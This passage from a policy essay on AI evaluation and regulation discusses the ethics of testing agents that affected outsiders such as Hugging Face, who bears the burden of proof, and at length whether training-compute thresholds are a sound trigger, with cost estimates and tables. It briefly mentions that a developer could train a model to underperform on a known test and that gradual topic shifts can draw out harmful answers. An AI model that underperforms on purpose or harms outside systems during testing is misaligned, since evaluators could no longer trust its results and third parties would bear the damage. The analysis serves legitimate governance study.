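Whatever the court decides, these incidents raise an ethical question about consent, which medical researchers have long had to address. Hugging Face and its customers never agreed to take part in ExploitGym. In the biology trial, by contrast, an ethics board approved the plan, and every participant gave written consent, received payment and could leave at any time.

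Testers can't ask everyone on the internet for permission, so they have to protect outsiders without it. They should use isolated systems, watch the agents closely and be able to stop them at once. If something still goes wrong, testers owe the people affected a prompt warning, a full account and compensation. OpenAI took three months to tell the Australian government, which was far too slow.

California argues that the possible harm to outsiders outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. Tests are worth running because it is better to discover a dangerous ability before release than afterwards, but that doesn't justify exposing outsiders to harm when a simulation could give the same warning. AISI tested Mythos Preview's attacks on a simulated network, and Barnes's team had people make up the replies a fraud victim might send.

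Testing an agent on a sealed network is safer but can be less realistic, because the network lacks much of what the agent would encounter on the internet. If a realistic test requires contact with outside systems, testers could ask particular companies to volunteer theirs.

The case for strict liability is stronger for tests than for finished products, because the tester controls the experiment and the people harmed may get nothing from it. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) reports growing support for the idea but warns that it might not work and could discourage open-source development. According to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, several US senators from both parties also want civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models. Liability could give companies a reason to hide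 incidents, so it would work better alongside mandatory reporting.

### Who has to prove what

Some people who fear human extinction from AI object that testing puts the burden of proof on evaluators, when developers should have to prove that a model is safe before they build it. Companies can build and release a model unless someone shows that it is dangerous, and small evaluation groups have to look for the evidence with limited time and access. If they find no danger, the company can release the model, even though such a result can't establish that it is safe. These critics also complain that testing has taken money and talent away from campaigns for a law requiring developers to prove safety first.

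Legislators decide who bears the burden of proof, and the same tests can be used whether it falls on developers or regulators. Since 1938, American drug makers have had to give regulators evidence that a new drug is safe before selling it, and since 1962 they have also had to prove that it works. Those laws depend on people who can run drug trials and judge the results. A law that required AI developers to prove safety would need similar experts, and many of them now work for the evaluation groups that critics want defunded.

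A company can also accept the burden voluntarily, as Anthropic did when it added safeguards to Claude Opus 4. Fladgate reports that OpenAI cancelled the release of its latest model in September 2026 over safety concerns. These decisions show that a company can act without conclusive proof of danger, although it may decide differently when the commercial cost is higher.

The critics' alternative would amount to a ban if it demanded certainty, because no set of tests can rule out every danger from a general-purpose model. Some critics openly argue for a ban. Legislators who want to allow some models would have to say what counts as enough evidence, such as tests showing that a model gives a novice no more than a stated amount of help.

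The objection is right about current American federal policy, because the hacking test under Order 14409 is voluntary and its criteria are secret.

### Proposals for a science of evaluation

Some weaknesses of current tests are fairly simple to fix. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome before the trial began and their analysis plan before they knew who had used AI. If developers and evaluators also agreed on how to score cheating before testing a model, neither could choose a rule after seeing which one gave a convenient result. They would still need a way to handle surprises, but they could publish their reasons for any change.

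AISI suggests testing models repeatedly, including after major updates or when outsiders find better ways to bring out a model's abilities. The changed results for Mythos Preview support this proposal. Repeated testing would cost more than a single test before release, and regulators would have to decide which updates were large enough to require a new test.

Tests also need to become harder and more realistic. AISI plans to add active defenders to its simulated networks, because undefended networks will soon fail to distinguish between the strongest models. According to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic argued in November 2026 that single questions and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves in longer conversations. A user might get a harmful answer by gradually changing the subject, even if the model would refuse a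 direct request.

Researchers could use occasional trials with people to check which quick tests predict real results. If a virology exam did not predict how much a model helped novices, regulators could give the exam less weight. Hong and colleagues also recommend recording each step participants complete, because this can show partial progress when few people finish. But a test that predicted results for one generation of models might not do so for the next, so researchers would have to keep repeating the trials.

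Scientists must also agree on what evaluation results mean. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) argues that NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, should help scientists reach this kind of agreement on AI policy in general. His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose scientists discuss the evidence until they agree or explain why they can't. They use fixed terms for likelihood and record disagreements.

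NeurIPS could bring together many of the right experts. Bommasani acknowledges that the conference depends heavily on AI companies for money, but he thinks conflict-of-interest rules could manage the problem. The climate panel has published only six major assessments in 37 years. A similar process would be too slow to judge individual AI models, but it could produce shared standards for scoring cheating and for how much effort testers should put into elicitation.

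## Whether training compute is a sound trigger for regulation

Thorough tests can take skilled people weeks or months, so no regulator can run them on every model. Lawmakers use training compute to pick out the few models worth testing this way. It is fair to judge a compute threshold by how well it selects models for closer inspection, because it can't measure danger.

### The case for a first filter

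Heim and Koessler favour compute because regulators can use it early and cheaply. A developer can estimate training compute from its plans before the run begins. Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, so they can check the figure without seeing the model or its data. Large runs are expensive, so a high threshold spares universities and small start-ups. A developer could also evade a known test by training a model to do badly on it while keeping its real abilities, but cutting compute to stay below a threshold usually produces a weaker model.

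The connection between compute and danger is looser. More compute lowers a model's loss, the error in its predictions. Lower loss usually brings greater ability, and greater ability usually brings greater risk. But abilities can appear abruptly while loss falls smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3. Early versions got almost all arithmetic problems wrong, and performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 training operations. Risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself.

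Heim and Koessler therefore want test results, not the threshold, to determine the safeguards. A developer might have to protect a model's weights as a precaution, but could relax the protection if tests found little danger. The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before it starts a full ecological risk assessment.

A compute threshold can make many errors and still be useful if false alarms do little harm and officials have another way to catch the models it misses. The EU AI Act meets both conditions better than SB 53, because developers can contest their classification and the Commission can designate smaller models. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller models might also pose catastrophic risks, but left them to future legislation.

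### Why 10^26 and 10^25

Nobody has published a calculation that links either threshold to a dangerous ability. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) found that none of the policies justified its threshold over a lower or higher one. Hooker led the research non-profit of Cohere, an AI developer, at the time. Two lawyers, Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, wrote in *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) that the EU and the United States had still not explained why their thresholds differed.

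Officials have given partial reasons for their compute thresholds. When Scott Wiener defended SB 1047 in 2024, he wrote that a threshold of 10^26 operations excluded many models known to "lack the ability to cause critical harm", according to ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* His office said on the California Senate's website that a model above the threshold would be substantially more powerful than any existing system. The threshold was about five times the estimated 2 × 10^25 operations used to train GPT-4.

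Wiener's argument justifies exempting models that testers had already examined. It doesn't show where danger begins between 2 × 10^25 and 10^26. Once testers have examined models above 10^26 and found them harmless, the same argument supports raising the threshold.

The European Commission justifies its threshold by saying that the abilities of models above 10^25 "are not yet well enough understood" (quoted in Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn). That is a reason to put the threshold near the largest models of 2023, but it would support 5 × 10^24 or 2 × 10^25 equally well.

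The Understanding AI article *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained* called the American compute threshold arbitrary. Executive Order 14110 used the threshold only as a placeholder, but California and New York later wrote it into law.

A Treasury rule on American investment in Chinese AI companies, in force since January 2025, uses different thresholds. It bans certain deals involving systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, or 10^24 if the training data were mainly biological sequences, and requires investors to report certain deals involving systems above 10^23. Heim and Koessler argue that a stricter duty should have a higher threshold. The United States did the opposite, banning investments at a tenth of the compute that triggered reporting by American developers under Order 14110. This difference makes sense only because the Treasury rule was about rivalry with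 China.

Any dividing line between models will be partly arbitrary, so an arbitrary number can still work as a filter. The missing explanation matters more when the number needs changing, because officials can't tell whether a threshold still serves its purpose if nobody recorded the purpose. The lack of an explanation also makes public criticism harder. Even ABC News' explanatory article mistook the threshold for a speed of 10^26 operations a second, which is a million times the capacity at which Order 14110 required owners to report a data centre.

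### The thresholds in dollars

In 2024 Clark, in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, converted the thresholds into money. He assumed that an Nvidia H100 chip could perform 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second and that training would achieve 40% of that speed. In an hour, one chip would perform:

2 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600 = 2.88 × 10^18 operations

At that rate, 10^26 operations take 34.7 million chip-hours, or about 72 days on 20,000 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs $69 million. Clark multiplied this by 1.5 to allow for bugs and failed runs, to get $104 million. The same calculation puts the European threshold at $10.4 million. Many companies had already spent that much on a run, so Clark predicted that the EU would have to regulate more of them than it expected.

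The estimate depends on the price of chip time. With Clark's allowance for failures, 10^26 operations cost $52 million at $1 per chip-hour and $156 million at $3. Newer chips also do more work for the same money. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the compute a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. If that trend held from early 2024 to the end of 2026, Clark's $104 million would fall to about $43 million, and the cost of reaching the European threshold would fall to about $4 million. Actual rents could differ because they also depend on how many companies are competing for chips.

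Other assumptions change the estimate as much as the price does. Clark estimated $119 million using older A100 chips, before allowing for failures, while the rental prices that Sastry and colleagues used imply more than $500 million.

This uncertainty affects laws that set a minimum training cost. Wiener added the $100 million minimum to SB 1047 to avoid burdening start-ups, as Transformer's *Wiener* reported. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn describe the same minimum in New York's RAISE Act as signed in December 2025. By Clark's 2024 figures, a run of 10^26 operations would reach $100 million on A100 chips, but on H100 chips it would do so only if failed attempts counted. As chips improve, $100 million buys more operations, so a fixed minimum exempts larger and larger runs.

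### How better algorithms change what a threshold covers

Cheaper chips let more developers afford 10^26 operations, but they don't change what a model can learn from them. Better algorithms do. If developers need g times less compute each year to produce the same ability, an ability that first took C₀ operations will take, after t years:

C = C₀ / g^t

Suppose an ability needed 10^26 operations in 2023 and efficiency improves threefold a year. By 2026 it needs 10^26 ÷ 27, or about 3.7 × 10^24, which is below both the American and the European thresholds.

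The rate at which algorithms improve is uncertain. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research suggesting that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, or increasing it about 2.5-fold a year. The other rates in this table show how much the answer depends on that estimate.

| Efficiency gain per year | Compute needed after three years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
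|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 years |
| 2.5-fold | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.5 years |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| 4-fold | 1.6 × 10^24 | 1.7 years |

Progress can also come in jumps. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn mention Griffin, a Google DeepMind design that performed about as well as standard models after training on less than a sixth as much text.

The effects of better algorithms and cheaper chips multiply. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year and chips improve at the rate Heim and Koessler cite, an ability that cost $104 million would cost about $1.4 million three years later.

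Whether the threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. If legislators want to cover every model with a given ability, a threshold of 10^26 set in 2023 should have dropped to about 3.7 × 10^24 by 2026. If they want to cover only models near the frontier, it should have risen with the largest training runs. At the fourfold yearly growth that Heim and Koessler report, it would have reached 6.4 × 10^27 by 2026, more than 1,700 times the lower figure.

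Heim and Koessler see reasons both to raise the threshold and to lower it. Lowering it would subject many small developers to regulation and give regulators more models than they could examine. If society became better at defending itself, a given ability would be less dangerous and might no longer need the same scrutiny.

### Large models and small ones

Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too unstable for any fixed compute threshold. In about two years, the average score of the best small models on a public leaderboard rose from 39% to 77%. Meta's Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. Cohere's Aya 23 outperformed BLOOM despite having only 4.5% as many parameters.

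These comparisons are weaker evidence against compute thresholds than they seem. Training compute depends on the amount of training text as well as the number of parameters, so a small model can make up some of the difference by training on more text. The comparisons are also between newer small models and older large ones, so they show that smaller models soon match last year's leading abilities, but not that a small model has led the field.

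Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replies that the most advanced language models have consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. If that continues, a threshold will cover the first general-purpose model with a new dangerous ability, but not the later models that reproduce that ability with less compute. Regulators would get early warning, but they would need other rules for the later models.

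### Compute that the thresholds don't count

Developers can improve a model without a larger training run by using more computation during inference, when the trained model is answering users. The model might write out long chains of reasoning, or produce many answers and choose the best. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that companies' turn to this method threatens rules based on the size of the main training run. Heim and Koessler had predicted in 2024 that improvements made after that run were unlikely to let a model skip several generations of scaling.

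A rough calculation, at 2N operations per token for a model with N parameters, shows how little such work would register. AISI let Claude Mythos Preview process up to 100 million tokens in each hacking attempt. For the largest Llama 3 model, the same number of tokens would take:

2 × (4.05 × 10^11) × 10^8 ≈ 8 × 10^19 operations

That is less than 1/400,000 of the compute used to train it. An attacker could therefore run a model for far longer without coming near a legal threshold.

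*Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing threshold law attaches duties to inference compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends including it in any measure of a model's performance. Including it in a trigger would be hard, because nobody knows before release how long users will let a model run. Regulators could more easily keep training compute as the trigger and require testers to give the model a large inference budget.

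Distillation is another way to get more ability from less training. A developer trains a small "student" model on the answers of a large "teacher". Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* points out that the student might stay below 10^25 operations while being nearly as capable as its teacher, although the EU could still designate it based on benchmarks. The RAISE Act, in the version Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn describe, covers models distilled from those above its threshold. SB 53 does not mention distillation.

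Poor definitions create further gaps. Hooker notes that many products pass a request through several models in turn, and that no policy explained whether to add up their compute. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn worry that developers might stop training just below a threshold and release worse models to avoid regulation. This risk is serious if crossing the threshold brings heavy duties, but a company would have little reason to weaken its best product to avoid filing a report.

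### Harmless models caught and dangerous ones missed

The clearest errors involve biology, for which Order 14110 set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations. The protein model xTrimoPGLM exceeded it about sixfold, yet Hooker reports that models of this kind did not seem decidedly riskier than earlier ones. Galactica-120B, a language model for science, could work with biological sequences but probably fell outside the rule because such sequences made up less than half its training data. A developer could deliberately avoid the biology threshold in the same way, by adding non-biological data.

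Small models can be dangerous. Developers built one such model, MegaSyn, to help discover drugs while avoiding toxic molecules. When researchers reversed that goal, it generated tens of thousands of toxic molecules in under six hours, including known chemical weapons. Someone would still have had to make them, but no compute threshold designed for large language models would have covered MegaSyn.

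Lowering the general threshold enough to catch such tools would be impractical. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* counts more than 200 models above 10^23 operations, compared with two in 2017. Heim and Koessler also doubt that compute is the right measure for specialised biological tools, whose abilities depend more on data quality. Rules for particular uses, or checks on people who buy synthetic DNA, would address these dangers more directly.

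It is harder to prove that a threshold has misclassified a general-purpose model. GPT-4 fell between the two thresholds, so the EU would have treated it as a possible systemic risk while SB 1047 would have exempted it. Wiener argued that such models could not cause critical harm, in which case the European threshold caught harmless models from the start. The Commission argued that nobody understood them well enough, and if it was right, the American threshold missed models that deserved testing.

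Compute can also be high for reasons unrelated to danger. Hooker notes that models usually need more compute for each additional language, so a threshold may burden developers of multilingual models. Safety training can make a model much less likely to help an attacker, but it barely changes the model's total training compute.

### Other possible triggers

Legislators have several alternatives, and most existing laws combine at least two triggers.

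| Trigger | Where it appears | When a developer knows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's revenue | SB 53, for the heaviest duties | Before training | Misses a well-funded newcomer |
| Cost of training | SB 1047 | Before training, roughly | Changes with chip prices |
| Capability test | Order 14409 | After training | A developer can game the test |
| Number of users | EU AI Act, as one criterion | After release | Too late for dangers inside the company |
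| Official designation | EU AI Act | When officials decide | Hard to predict |
| Type of use | Colorado's 2024 AI law | When someone puts the model to that use | Ignores general abilities |

A 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper proposes regulating the large companies that develop the most powerful models, much as American law regulates banks and insurers. Duties on a whole company could cover inference, distillation and models it uses only internally. But legislators would still need a way to decide which companies to regulate. LawAI, a legal research institute, prefers combining compute thresholds with other measures over using thresholds based only on the developer. SB 53 uses both compute and revenue.

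An early draft of SB 1047 was meant to account for algorithms that achieve the same performance with less compute. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, it covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model likely to perform as well as one on common benchmarks. Developers would have had to predict benchmark scores before training, and Heim and Koessler consider such forecasts highly unreliable.

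User numbers measure a different kind of risk. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face told ABC News that widely used products could do more harm to society than larger experimental models. The EU presumes that a model has a high impact on its market if it has at least 10,000 registered business users. This is a sensible trigger for rules on biased or unreliable answers, which do more damage as more people depend on them, but a single user could be enough for a biological attack.

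"Effective compute" adjusts training compute for improvements in algorithms, much as economists adjust prices for inflation. A law could set its threshold at 10^25 operations at the algorithmic efficiency of 2023. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using effective compute for now, because researchers have not agreed which measure of performance to use and outsiders would need company secrets to check the result.

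Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically to the top percentiles of each year's models, using an index of several measures instead of compute alone. The number of models covered would depend on how many people released, so a rule for the top 1% would cover 10 models out of 1,000 and 100 out of 10,000, even if the 9,000 additional models were trivial. Heim and Koessler mention a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run, which would let one company change its rivals' duties. If a company trained a model with 10^28 operations, the threshold would rise to 10^27 and exempt a competitor's model that used 5 × 10^26.

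### Who may change the number

Every fixed threshold needs revision, and LawAI calls updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy. The European Commission can amend its threshold by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. California's SB 53 requires only an annual reassessment, as the Center for Data Innovation notes. The state's Department of Technology must complete the first by January 1, 2027, but only the legislature can change the definition.

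Delegation is faster, but it lets officials decide who must obey the law. Companies could also lobby a small agency with less publicity than if they lobbied a legislature. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) recommends regular reviews, fixed procedures, a competent agency with enough money and expert advice, and limits on the changes the agency can make. A survey cited by *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* provides some evidence for regular deadlines. US agencies were more likely to review their rules when they had a clear interval for doing so, and all of them said reviews had led to improvements at least some of the time.

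American agencies could also let a new threshold take effect and invite public comment afterwards. This would suit a fast-moving technology, but developers would have to comply before the agency had answered their objections. Under the courts' "major questions doctrine", an agency also needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political significance, and LawAI thinks the definition of frontier AI could be one. If so, Congress would have to grant the power explicitly, which would at least put the decision to delegate on record.

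Delegation is easiest to defend when the legislature chooses the purpose and the agency takes the measurements. An agency can estimate how fast algorithms are improving. But whether to lower the compute threshold to 3.7 × 10^24 to track a fixed ability, or raise it to 6.4 × 10^27 to track the frontier, is a decision about how much risk and regulation society should accept.

The EU AI Act gives the Commission mixed instructions on where to set the compute threshold. It defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which implies a rising threshold. But it also requires the Commission to consider better algorithms, which could justify a lower threshold, and more efficient hardware. Heim and Koessler point out that hardware efficiency affects how many developers can afford a given number of operations, not how dangerous the resulting model is. The Commission could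 cite the Act to justify raising or lowering the threshold, and Parliament would have no clear standard for judging whether the Commission had complied.
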